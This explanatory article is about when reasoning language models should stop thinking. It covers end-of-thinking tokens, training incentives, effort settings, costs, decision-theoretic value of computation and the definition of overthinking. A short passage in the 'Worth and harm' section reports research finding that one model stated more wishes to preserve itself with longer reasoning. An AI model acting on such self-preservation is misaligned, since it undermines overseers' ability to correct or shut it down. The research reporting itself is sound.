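# When a reasoning model should stop thinking, and how that choice affects safety

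## How a reasoning model thinks, and what ends the thinking

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 made the design popular in 2024, and two years later it is standard among the leading models. The model generates the reasoning as text, in the same way as the answer. The reasoning can run from a few lines to tens of thousands of words, and it has to end before the answer can begin. Deciding when it should end is both an economic problem and a safety problem.

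"Reasoning" and "thinking" are technical terms here. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, uses them to refer to the written trace and warns against taking them to mean that the model reasons as people do.

### One question, token by token

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process to generate the rest.

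Suppose the question is how many pencils a teacher has left after buying 7 packs of 12 and handing out 59. A conventional model may give a number immediately. A reasoning model might first write, "7 packs of 12 make 84. 84 minus 59 is 25. Check: 25 plus 59 is 84." These are its reasoning tokens. It then writes a special end-of-thinking token, which closes the reasoning, and gives the user the answer, "25 pencils are left." The reasoning can help because the 84 and the subtraction are already in the text the model is working from when it writes the answer.

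*Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) describes how a model can stop thinking without a separate clock or supervisor. At every step, the end-of-thinking token is one of the tokens the model can sample, and sampling it ends the reasoning and starts the answer. If p(t) is the probability that the model gives to this token at step t, the reasoning lasts beyond n steps with probability (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(n)). If p(t) stayed at one in a thousand, the reasoning would average 1,000 tokens, though one run might stop after 100 and another after 3,000. In a real model p(t) changes with everything written so far, but the sampling is still random, so the same model can think for quite different lengths about the same question.

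The model in the pencil example could have stopped after "84 minus 59 is 25", because the check changed nothing. If it had written 35 instead, the check would have caught the mistake, so whether the extra tokens are worth writing depends on how likely a mistake was. Brown and colleagues recorded a real case with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a question about a pie chart whose answer is 107 degrees. They cut the reasoning at successive points and had the model answer from each one. The answer was 107 after 1,235 tokens, changed to 106, went back to 107, and stayed there from 1,573 tokens onward. On 500 traces from a standard mathematics benchmark, 88% contained an early correct answer that survived every later check. In those traces, the median first appearance of that answer was about a fifth of the way through the text. These results are for a small model doing mathematics and may not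 hold for other models or tasks.

### Why training makes the reasoning long

Developers make reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this process in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took an ordinary language model and told it to put its reasoning between two markers and its answer after them. They gave it problems with checkable answers, such as math problems with known results or coding problems with tests.

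An earlier version of the same work, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the arithmetic. For each question the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero at this stage, wrote 16 responses. Each earned a reward for a correct answer and an equally weighted one for using the markers properly. Training then compared each response with the rest of its group through a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = (reward of this response − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

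If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all 16 are properly formatted, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the whole text of the correct responses more likely, including the reasoning, which nobody has graded. During training, the responses grew steadily longer, with more checking and more changes of approach, while the average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

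That formula doesn't include length. A correct answer gets the same reward after 300 tokens as after 30,000, so a check that catches one error in ten thousand still raises the expected reward. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified reasoner. A problem takes K successful moves to solve. At each step the reasoner can try to advance, idle, or stop and answer, and only the correctness of the answer counts. Another attempt can only raise the chance of reaching K. So for any reasoner that stops after a finite time on average, some more persistent reasoner scores higher, and any pressure to stop has to come from something other than the reward for correctness.

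In practice, much of that pressure comes from the cap on response length. DeepSeek's researchers capped responses at 32,768 tokens for about the first 8,200 training steps, then raised the cap to 65,536. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that response length and performance both jumped at that step.

The theorem assumes that a reasoner never loses progress it has made. The pie-chart trace is a small counterexample, because the model had the right answer and temporarily abandoned it. So although the theorem explains the lack of an incentive to be brief, it cannot establish that longer reasoning always gives better answers.

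Responses may also be long partly because of how training calculates the loss. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm that averages the loss over all the tokens in a response. This averaging dilutes the penalty for a wrong answer when the response is long, so training favours long responses on problems the model keeps failing. When answers are correct, the same averaging favours short responses. The supporting experiment found a correlation between length and loss in a model of 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. This makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how much of the length in large models it explains.

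### One long chain, many chains, or more actions

A developer can use extra computing power on a question without making the chain of reasoning longer. The model can write many separate chains, and a program then picks the most common answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the mathematics examination with one chain per problem and 86.7% with this kind of vote, according to Guo and colleagues. Sixteen chains written in parallel use roughly sixteen times as many tokens as one, but the user need not wait much longer. However, separate chains cannot build on each other, whereas a later line in a single chain can correct an earlier one.

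A model working as an agent can also open another file, run a test, or search the web. Actions like these bring in facts that more reasoning would not supply.

The discussion below covers serial reasoning, in which a model works through a single chain. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, call lengthening this chain "sequential scaling". Effort settings in commercial products can change more than the chain's length. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a higher effort level makes the coding agent think longer, read more files, check more, and take more steps before it returns to the user. Raschka explains that the top setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Ultra, reasons about as hard as the level below it but adds four subagents to speed up the work. An experiment that compares two effort settings on an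 agent may therefore be measuring several changes at once.

### Who sets the length

Users control how much a model reasons mainly through the effort setting, which offers named levels rather than a fixed number of tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has five levels. The descriptions below summarize those in *Effort*, Anthropic's guide for developers.

| Level | Token use | Suggested for |
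|---|---|---|
| low | Large savings, with some loss of capability | Simple tasks where speed and cost matter most |
| medium | Moderate savings | Agent tasks that must balance speed, cost and quality |
| high (default) | As much as the task needs | Complex reasoning and difficult programming |
| xhigh | Extended work | Agent and coding tasks of more than half an hour |
| max | No constraint | The deepest analysis, or measuring the model's ceiling |

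Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A separate hard limit caps the total tokens for reasoning and reply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, warns that a response can hit its cap before any visible answer appears, so the user pays for the reasoning but gets no answer. It suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first.

In the ChatGPT app, a user of GPT-6 picks Medium, High, Extra High or Pro. The first three run on GPT-6 Sol, and Pro runs on a different model, GPT-6 Astra.

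Providers influence how much a model thinks before the user chooses a level. They train the model to respond to the levels, and they choose the default, which most users presumably never change. The default is high for Fable 5.2 and medium for the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5. Providers also set the minimum. Users cannot turn off thinking in Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists no setting without reasoning for GPT-6 Astra, though some smaller models in the family have one. Anthropic cautions that the same level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5, so two experiments run at "high" may be testing different amounts of thinking.

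A program outside the model can also end the thinking. *ThinkBrake* (2025) describes one that compares the probability of the most likely next token with that of the end-of-thinking token, and inserts the latter when the gap becomes small. *EAT* (2025) describes a program that tries out an end-of-thinking token at intervals and measures how uncertain the model is about the token that would follow it. The program ends the reasoning once that uncertainty levels off. If the model's probabilities are hidden, the program can measure the uncertainty on a second, smaller model instead. *EAT* reports stopping Claude 3.7 early this way, with a second model small enough to run locally.

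Unless someone intervenes, the length of the reasoning depends on the tokens the model samples. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, written in mid-2026 for slightly older Claude models, explains that the model determines for each request whether to think and how much. At low effort, it may answer a simple factual question without reasoning. The effort level reaches the model as part of the prompt, and a user can also discourage thinking with an ordinary sentence such as "Answer directly without deliberating." Even when the user sets the effort level, the model still generates the end-of-thinking token, and the setting only changes how early or late that token is likely to come.

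### What a token costs

Providers bill reasoning tokens as output, which costs more than input, whether or not the user can see them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $40 per million output tokens and $8 per million input tokens. OpenAI says a response usually uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. At Fable's price, 500 reasoning tokens cost 2 cents and 50,000 cost $2. Reasoning can easily make up most of the bill. In a sample usage record that Anthropic publishes for developers, 312 of the 348 output tokens were used for thinking. Raising the effort changes the number of tokens but not the price per token.

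More reasoning tokens also mean a longer wait, because the model writes them one at a time. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra*, a reseller's listing, shows a speed of about 47 tokens per second for that model, so 10,000 reasoning tokens delay the answer by about three and a half minutes. Fable 5.2 users can shorten the wait with a fast mode that runs up to two and a half times as fast for double the price.

The energy used by any one request is harder to estimate. Each token takes another pass through the network, so generating ten times as much reasoning takes very roughly ten times the electricity. But the electricity per token depends on the model, the chips and how many requests the chips are handling at once.

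### Worth and harm

Longer reasoning uses more compute, which the training reward mostly ignores, and providers acknowledge that its returns diminish. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5.2 that high effort provides most of the gain and that max effort often adds only a little. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 still overthinks simple questions. Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. Gema and colleagues asked models to count two objects in a prompt padded with irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning lengthened. The effect depends on the task, since models remained highly accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks even with extended reasoning.

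The other question is whether the choice of length changes how often a model does harm, by helping with a dangerous request, deceiving its user or cheating on a task. A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more room both to notice that a request is dangerous and to work out how to fulfil it. In the same experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 made more statements about wanting to preserve itself when it reasoned for longer, while other models showed different patterns. These were all models from 2025, and what a model writes about itself in a questionnaire is only indirect evidence of how it behaves.

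## The value of one more step of thought

The model in the pencil example calculated that 84 minus 59 is 25 and then checked the subtraction. Suppose the check took 20 tokens, which cost 0.08 cents at the price of Claude Fable 5.2, and that a correct answer is worth 10 cents to the user. If the first answer is wrong one time in 100 and the check always catches the mistake, checking is worth 0.1 cents on average, slightly more than it costs. At an error rate of one in 1,000, checking is worth only 0.01 cents, so the model should have stopped. Decision theorists worked out the general form of this comparison decades before reasoning models existed, with chess programs and medical advice in mind.

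### From chess to intensive care

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two standards of rationality. Type I rationality means reasoning in line with the axioms of decision theory, however much time and effort that takes. Type II rationality takes the time and effort into account, so a quick, rough decision can be the rational one. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) dates the distinction to 1952. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) places Type II rationality after 1968, the year Good proposed controlling a chess program's search by the same principle. A chess program can always examine another line of play, but most of those lines would not change its move.

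Horvitz and colleagues applied the idea to a medical emergency. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has difficulty breathing, and a program has to advise whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and nobody treats her, she may go into cardiac arrest. If she is only in mild distress, the ventilator needlessly exposes her to a long hospital stay and perhaps a fatal pneumonia. The program calculates p, the probability that she is in respiratory failure, from a network of 37 medical variables.

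For any value of p, the expected utility of ventilating her is

u(ventilate) = p × u(ventilate, failure) + (1 − p) × u(ventilate, no failure)

and the formula for not ventilating has the same form. The two are equal at some threshold, p*. To take made-up numbers, if a ventilator does 4 units of good to a patient who needs it and 1 unit of harm to a patient who doesn't, p* is 1/5, because 4 × 1/5 = 1 × 4/5.

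Computing p exactly takes a long time, so the program starts with a lower and an upper bound and narrows the gap between them. In a typical case, the gap halved every 36 seconds on the researchers' computer and was about 0.25 after 72 seconds. If the bounds at that point are 0.45 and 0.70, the best advice is to ventilate whatever the exact value of p, and more computing would only delay treatment. If they are 0.10 and 0.35, more computing could still change the advice.

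Horvitz and colleagues call the net benefit of computing for a further time t the expected value of computation, or EVC. In simplified notation,

EVC(t) = Σ P(pₜ) × u(best action at pₜ, after delay t) − u(best action at p₀, now)

Here p₀ is the program's current estimate, pₜ is an estimate it might reach after time t, and P(pₜ) is the probability it now assigns to reaching pₜ. The sum is over all possible values of pₜ. Delay lowers the first term because a ventilator helps a patient in respiratory failure less the later she gets it. The program alternates between computing and re-estimating the EVC, and gives its advice once the EVC is no longer positive. In sample cases from the intensive-care network, it could settle the decision well before it had finished computing p.

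### The formula

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald put the idea into a general form around 1990. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, explain it in terms of a reasoner that has some beliefs and can take various mental steps to improve them. With slightly simpler symbols, the value of computation for a single step is

VOC(x, b) = E[V(b′)] − V(b) − c

- b stands for the reasoner's current beliefs, and x for the step it is considering.
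- V(b) is the expected utility of the action that looks best given those beliefs.
- b′ stands for the beliefs the reasoner will have after the step. It doesn't know in advance what they will be, so E averages over the possibilities according to their probability.
- c is the cost of the step, in the same units as utility.

The first two terms together are the expected improvement in the decision, which is positive only if some possible result of the step would change the action. A check that could never change the answer therefore has a value of −c, however much confidence it adds.

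This version assumes that the reasoner acts straight after the step. Russell and Wefald's full definition lets it keep thinking. The improvement is then what it can expect from taking step x and continuing in the best possible way, weighed against the computation used by x and all the later steps. The full version usually takes too much computation, so programs approximate it. Even rough approximations can help. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, reports that Russell and Wefald's search program for the board game Othello was 13 times as efficient as the standard method, although such approximations routinely break the rules of probability.

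### Deliberation as a series of decisions

Hay and colleagues turned the question of when to stop into a sequential decision problem, of the type known as a Markov decision process. The state is the list of results so far. In each state the reasoner can either compute, which costs c and adds a result to the list, or stop, which ends the process and pays the expected utility of the option that now looks best. A good stopping rule maximizes

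expected utility of the option finally chosen − c × expected number of computations

This framework puts a limit on how much thinking can be rational. The reasoner could always stop immediately, so the optimal rule has to gain at least as much from its computations as it spends on them. It can't gain more than the value of perfect information, which is the expected utility of choosing with full knowledge minus the expected utility of choosing now. It follows that, under the optimal rule,

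expected number of computations ≤ value of perfect information ÷ c

If perfect information would be worth 10 cents and each step costs 0.1 cents, the optimal rule averages at most 100 steps.

Finding the optimal rule means looking ahead through every possible sequence of results. A simpler option is the myopic rule, which treats the next step of reasoning as the last one possible and continues only if the one-step formula gives a positive value. Hay and colleagues proved that the myopic rule never continues when the optimal rule would stop. If the myopic rule continues, then computing once and stopping is better than stopping now, so stopping now cannot be optimal.

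The myopic rule can stop when the optimal rule would continue, because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. A second theorem shows that stopping is optimal if the myopic rule would stop in the current state and in every state that further computation could lead to. Hay and colleagues used this to limit the number of simulations in a simple problem. A reasoner must choose between an option with a known success rate and one whose rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It can simulate the second option, but each simulation lowers its utility by c. The optimal rule runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 if c is 0.01.

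### An example worked in full

A small change to that problem removes the ceiling and makes the two rules differ. In this version, also from Hay and colleagues, option A succeeds with probability 1/2, while option B's probability of success is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0. Before choosing, the reasoner can simulate B any number of times, but each simulation reduces the payoff by c.

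A success is twice as likely if B's rate is 2/3 as if it is 1/3, and a failure is half as likely. Each success therefore doubles the odds that the rate is 2/3 and each failure halves them, so the reasoner only needs to know B's lead (its successes minus its failures), not the order of the results.

| B's lead | Chance that B's rate is 2/3 | Expected success rate of B | Best choice | Value of stopping |
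|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1/5 | 2/5 | A | 1/2 |
| −1 | 1/3 | 4/9 | A | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | either | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 5/9 | B | 5/9 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 3/5 | B | 3/5 |

At the start the lead is 0, and stopping is worth 1/2. One simulation will succeed or fail with equal chance, so the expected value of stopping after it is

1/2 × 5/9 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 19/36

This is 1/36 more than 1/2, so the first simulation is worth 1/36 before cost.

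Suppose it succeeds. B now has an expected success rate of 5/9, which is also the chance that the next simulation succeeds. If the reasoner runs one more simulation and then stops, it can expect

5/9 × 3/5 + 4/9 × 1/2 = 3/9 + 2/9 = 5/9

The extra simulation has no value because neither result would make A the better choice. A success would strengthen the case for B, and a failure would only return A and B to a tie. The myopic rule therefore stops here, however little compute the simulations take.

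But a tie is a position from which another simulation is worth 1/36. Let G be the net gain, after one success, from a plan that continues until the lead reaches 2 in either direction. The next simulation costs c. With probability 5/9 it brings the lead to 2 and the plan ends. With probability 4/9 it brings back the tie, and the reasoner simulates again for a net gain of 1/36 − c. That leaves B ahead or behind by one. Being behind by one has the same value of continuing as being ahead by one, so the reasoner can expect a further G in both cases:

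G = −c + 4/9 × (1/36 − c + G)

Multiplying out gives G = −c + 1/81 − 4c/9 + 4G/9. Collecting the terms in G gives

5G/9 = 1/81 − 13c/9

G = 1/45 − 13c/5

G is positive if c is below 1/117, so for any such c the optimal rule continues where the myopic rule stops. A plan that keeps simulating for longer doesn't raise this threshold, because when c is exactly 1/117, G is zero, and simulating at a lead of 2 would lose c for a chance to return to a position where continuing gains nothing.

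When c = 1/200, the myopic rule runs one simulation, for a net gain of 1/36 − 1/200, or about 0.023. The optimal rule runs 3.6 simulations on average. Half the time it ends by choosing B, with an expected value of 3/5, and otherwise it chooses A, with an expected value of 1/2. On average, this is 0.05 better than choosing at the start. Subtracting 0.018 for the simulations leaves a net gain of 0.032, about 40% more than that of the myopic rule.

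The number of simulations has no upper limit, because any two simulations that start from a tie end in a tie with probability 4/9. (Hay and colleagues print 1/3, a slip that doesn't affect their argument.) Knowing B's true rate would be worth only 1/12. About one run in 650 lasts at least 18 simulations, which at this price cost more than that. Hay and colleagues use the example to show that a rational reasoner can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. This can happen because the money already spent is gone, and at every tie the reasoner faces the same problem as at the start.

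The myopic rule is optimal when returns diminish, meaning each step improves the decision by less than the step before. Callaway and colleagues give an example where they don't, in which an emergency manager uses simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may be too noisy to justify leaving people where they are, so the myopic rule wouldn't run it, even though two or three could be enough.

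They also measured how much the one-step formula loses. In their task, a program predicts which of two outcomes will occur and wins or loses 1 point. It can think for up to 29 steps first, with a penalty for each step. They trained it to estimate the value of computation by mixing the one-step value, which is too low, with the value of perfect information, which is too high. The learned rule scored within about 5% of the optimal rule at every penalty they tried. It beat the one-step formula by 7% to 36% when the optimal rule took more than one step. When each step lost the program 0.1 points or more, the one-step formula was optimal.

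The value of one more step depends on what counts as a step. A single reasoning token almost never changes the answer, so a myopic rule that evaluated a language model's tokens one at a time would end the reasoning immediately. The benefit of continuing is more likely to show up if the rule evaluates a whole check or paragraph at a time.

### Why free information cannot hurt

If thinking used no time or other resources, an ideal reasoner would never have a reason to refuse more of it. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms presents Good's 1967 proof of this and traces a version of it to manuscript notes Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

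Suppose someone can choose an act now, or first perform a free experiment and then choose. For each result k and act j, let g(k, j) be the probability of the result multiplied by the expected utility of the act given that result. Then

value of choosing now = max over j of [Σ over k of g(k, j)]

value of choosing later = Σ over k of [max over j of g(k, j)]

Someone who waits for the result before choosing can pick the best act for each result, or still pick the act they would have chosen now. Choosing later is therefore never worth less than choosing now, and it is worth more if some result would make a different act strictly better. In the example above, choosing now was worth 18/36 and choosing after one simulation was worth 19/36.

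The proof depends on several assumptions, most of which Skyrms makes explicit:

- The information is free in money, time and effort.
- Getting it doesn't change the situation. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. Icard adds the case of a game in which the other players know that someone has looked and adjust their play.
- The decision maker is certain of updating correctly on the result and then choosing the best act. Someone who expects to misread the evidence, or to choose badly after reading it, may do better without it.
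- The decision maker has a single, well-behaved set of probabilities. Icard notes that people whose beliefs are a whole range of distributions may even pay to avoid information.
- The value of an act depends on what it brings about, and excludes what choosing it would reveal about the world.

The last assumption rules out evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had chosen them. Skyrms shows the failure with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a fairly reliable test predicted that the subject would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The experimenter offers a free look inside the opaque box. An evidential decision theorist expects to take both boxes after looking, whatever is inside. Taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the theorist refuses to look.

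Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a piece of Bayesian lore, that every apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning. On this view, anyone who makes that cost explicit is again weighing the quality of a choice against the cost of making it.

Good's proof is about experiments, but Skyrms shows that it extends to pure thought if the thinker trusts the process. This means that, supposing the thinking will leave her 70% sure of some claim, she should already consider the claim 70% likely. A reasoning model can fail this test. For example, Gema and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 counted objects less accurately after longer reasoning, so the extra reasoning would not have been worth doing even if it had taken no time or compute. The pie-chart trace, in which a model temporarily dropped a correct answer, is weaker evidence because the theorem is about averages, and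 a sound method can still go wrong on one question.

### Programs that can answer at any time

Practical work on stopping has concentrated on anytime algorithms. An anytime algorithm finds a rough solution quickly, improves it for as long as it runs, and returns its current solution if someone interrupts it. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, write the utility of a solution of quality q at time t as

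U(q, t) = value of quality q − cost of time t

The best time to interrupt the program is when this difference is largest. To predict that time, engineers traditionally build a performance profile, a model of how solution quality tends to grow with running time. They often have to run the program on more than a thousand problems to build one.

With a profile, a controller can set the running time in advance, an approach called fixed allocation that works well when progress is predictable. When progress is unpredictable, the controller can check the solution's quality at intervals and decide each time whether to continue. Hansen and Zilberstein developed this second approach in *Monitoring the Progress of Anytime Problem-Solving* (1996) and in later work.

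A hypothetical case shows why monitoring does better than a fixed allocation when progress is uncertain. A solution adds 100 points, each minute subtracts 5, and the program solves half of its problems in 2 minutes and the other half in 10. A fixed allocation of 2 minutes scores 50 − 10 = 40 on average, and one of 10 minutes scores 100 − 50 = 50. A monitor that stops the program as soon as the solution appears lets it run for 6 minutes on average and scores 100 − 30 = 70. If every problem took 6 minutes, a fixed allocation would do just as well without any checking. The advantage also depends on checks that take little time and on a program that can recognize a good solution.

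The choice between myopic and longer-sighted rules also applies to monitors. Many programs stall for a while before they improve again, so a myopic monitor can stop them too early. Svegliato and colleagues compared monitors on the travelling salesman problem, in which a program looks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. Monitors that looked ahead to the best future solution lost between 1% and 4% of the utility they would have had by stopping at the ideal time, compared with between 14% and 57% for myopic monitors. Svegliato and colleagues also found that predictions from the program's progress on the current problem gave smaller losses than performance profiles built in advance.

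Hay and colleagues tested a related method in the board game Go. Their program stopped simulating when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move on a small board, it won 64% of its games against a standard program.

In these terms, a reasoning budget is a fixed allocation, while *ThinkBrake* and *EAT* describe monitors. The comparison is limited, because a program for the travelling salesman problem can measure the length of its tour and keep the best one it has found, whereas a language model usually has no such measure of its current answer. A monitor therefore has to rely on indirect signs, such as the model's uncertainty, and may stop the model at an answer that is worse than an earlier one.

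### Human thinking as a use of scarce resources

Psychologists have used the same theory to explain how people think. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) proposes to understand human cognition as the best use of limited computational resources. A researcher specifies the task, the available mental operations and the resources each one uses, works out the best way to use them, and compares the result with what people do. Many apparent errors might turn out to be sensible ways to save those resources.

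Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, summarize several such models, including two by Callaway and co-workers. One treats planning as a series of simulated moves, each valuable partly for the further simulations it makes possible. The other treats trying to remember something as a search with a stopping rule. When someone can't recall a name, a strong feeling of knowing it makes further searching worthwhile, while a weak feeling is a reason to give up. Other researchers have used the value of computation as a training reward for language models.

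Critics object that a researcher who can choose the costs freely can make any behaviour look optimal. In the example with options A and B, never simulating B is optimal if a simulation costs 1/36 or more, simulating once and stopping is optimal if it costs between 1/117 and 1/36, and persisting is optimal at some lower cost. If the researcher infers the cost from a person's behaviour, the claim that the person is rational has no content.

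Icard accepts part of this point. He says that adding assumptions about mental operations and the resources they use gives a researcher more chances to be wrong, but argues that it also offers more insight. In their response to commentaries on the article, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) defend resource-rational analysis as a method for studying how people think, why they differ, and how their thinking could improve. Such a method can be useful even if people often fall short of the optimum.

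These replies work only if the costs can be estimated independently of the behaviour they are meant to explain. A researcher could estimate the cost in one task and use it to predict behaviour in another. Someone who stops after one simulation when the prize is $1 and each simulation costs 2 cents should continue past a first success when the prize is $10, because the cost has fallen from 1/50 of the prize to 1/500. If the person still stops, the explanation fails. Language models are easier to study in this respect because tokens have a price and take a measurable time, but the value of a correct answer and the harm of a bad one are still matters of judgment.

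### Deciding how long to decide

Estimating the value of more computation also takes effort, so a reasoner who wants to spend that effort wisely has to decide how long to think about how long to think, and so on. The decision theorist Leonard Savage suspected in 1954 that any formal treatment of thinking as an act "leads to fruitless and endless regression". The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had argued in 1949 that if acting intelligently required intelligent deliberation first, nobody could ever begin.

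The regress is also a practical problem. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues studied machines that plan while the world changes around them, such as a Mars rover in the path of a sandstorm. They found that working out the best division of time between planning and acting takes appreciably more computation than solving the planning problem itself. Dividing time between those two tasks is a new problem, and it is harder still. They used a myopic estimate that the machine recalculates at every step, and it performed well in their experiments. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, had earlier studied how to divide resources between solving a problem and reasoning about how to solve it.

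Ian Hacking replied to Savage in 1967 that the higher levels of deliberation usually take too little effort to matter. A scientist may spend ten minutes with a pencil deciding whether to run an exact calculation or a quick approximation, when the calculation itself takes hours of computer time. Icard finds this reasonable for the scientist but points out that it offers no guarantee in general. He proposes that the agent instead use a reflex to choose between thinking and acting at each point, with very little computation and based on a few simple cues such as how much is at stake. If the reflex triggers more thinking, the agent can think about anything, including how to think, and then the reflex operates again. The regress ends because the reflex itself involves no reasoning.

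Savage's second worry was that standard decision theory assumes people know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. Someone betting on a remote digit of π should therefore simply bet on the right digit. The philosopher Schwarz gives the example of an agent who can go left, go right, or calculate which is better before going. Whichever direction the calculation would favour, the agent could have taken it directly and saved the effort, so calculating never seems to be the best option. Including only plans that the agent knows how to carry out resolves the puzzle, because this excludes "take the better path" when the agent doesn't yet know which path is better. Hay and colleagues build this into their model by treating the result of a computation as unknown until the reasoner has done the computation, like the result of an experiment.

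Icard also concludes that if consulting decision theory is itself a form of deliberation, and the theory sometimes recommends acting without deliberation, then nobody can follow it by consulting it before every choice. The theory can still guide someone who designs an agent or judges one afterwards. A designer can do most of the computation beforehand and give the agent a rule that takes little computation to apply. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay used reinforcement learning to train such rules for a program that plays the board game Hex. When the number of computations was small, the learned rules chose them better than the standard method did.

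In a reasoning model, emitting the end-of-thinking token works as a reflex of this kind, because weighing that token against the others takes no extra computation. Training sets the reflex in advance, and if training rewards only correctness, the reflex doesn't take c into account.

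## Thinking too long and thinking too little

Training that rewards only correct answers does not penalize extra tokens, so a model trained this way will probably stop too late on many questions. It might also stop too early on others. The value of computation precisely defines both mistakes, but they are hard to measure.

### Defining the mistakes

Suppose a model has reached an answer and could either give it or reason for a few more paragraphs. A model that stops well continues while the value of computation is positive and stops once it isn't. It can go wrong in these ways:

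| Mistake | What the model does | Expected effect of more reasoning on the answer | Value of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful overthinking | Continues | None, or too small to cover the cost | Negative |
| Harmful overthinking | Continues | Makes it worse | Negative even if tokens were free |
| Underthinking | Stops, or drops a promising idea | Improves it by more than the cost | Positive |

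Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, in *Thinking Past the Answer*, divide overthinking in much the same way, but base the division on the outcome. They find the first point in a chain at which the model would answer correctly if made to answer. They call the thinking after that point verbose if the model's final answer is also correct, and harmful if it is wrong.

Underthinking can mean that a model stops reasoning too soon, or that it keeps reasoning but drops one line of thought after another without finishing any. In the second case, a model can underthink even while writing a very long chain. The value of computation covers this case too, because it applies to each step the model could take next. A model chooses the wrong step if it starts a new line of thought when finishing the current one would have been more useful.

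### A check that changes nothing

With an error rate of one in 100 and the prices assumed earlier, the final check in the pencil example was worth making, even though it left the answer unchanged and so was wasteful judged by its outcome. The transcripts of 100 such questions would show 99 checks that changed nothing, yet skipping all 100 would cost 2 cents more overall than making them.

The definitions in the table therefore depend on the expected result of further thinking, given the information available when the model continued. By these definitions, the check was not overthinking. If the error rate were one in 1,000, the same check would be wasteful, even when it caught a mistake. Similarly, a sound method of checking will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, but it counts as harmful overthinking only if it lowers accuracy on average.

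Experimenters can estimate the expected effect of more reasoning by averaging outcomes over many chains. But when they pick the best stopping point for each chain after seeing the outcomes, they use information that no model has when it decides whether to stop. The savings they find are therefore an upper limit on what a real stopping rule could achieve.

### What hindsight would save

Brown and colleagues' small model typically settled on the correct answer about a fifth of the way through a chain. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) made a similar measurement on three other small models, dividing the number of the step where the correct answer first appears by the total number of steps. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, all three models continued well past that step in more than half of their responses.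 In one response, the model reached the answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the three, did no better on this measure than a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

*ThinkBrake* measured how much a perfect stopping rule would help. It took reasoning chains written by Qwen3-4B-Thinking, inserted an end-of-thinking token after each sentence in turn, and recorded the answer the model then gave. Using the correct answers to choose the best stopping point for each chain raised accuracy by 8% and cut thinking tokens by 72%. The reduction in tokens was 54% in mathematics and 89% on tasks that required correct calls to software tools. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), this kind of stopping corrected 61% of the failures.

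In one of their examples, the model had to find how many different values 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 + 1 can take when brackets are added. It worked out that there are four (144, 126, 122 and 121), but then decided to check all 14 ways of placing the brackets and answered 14.

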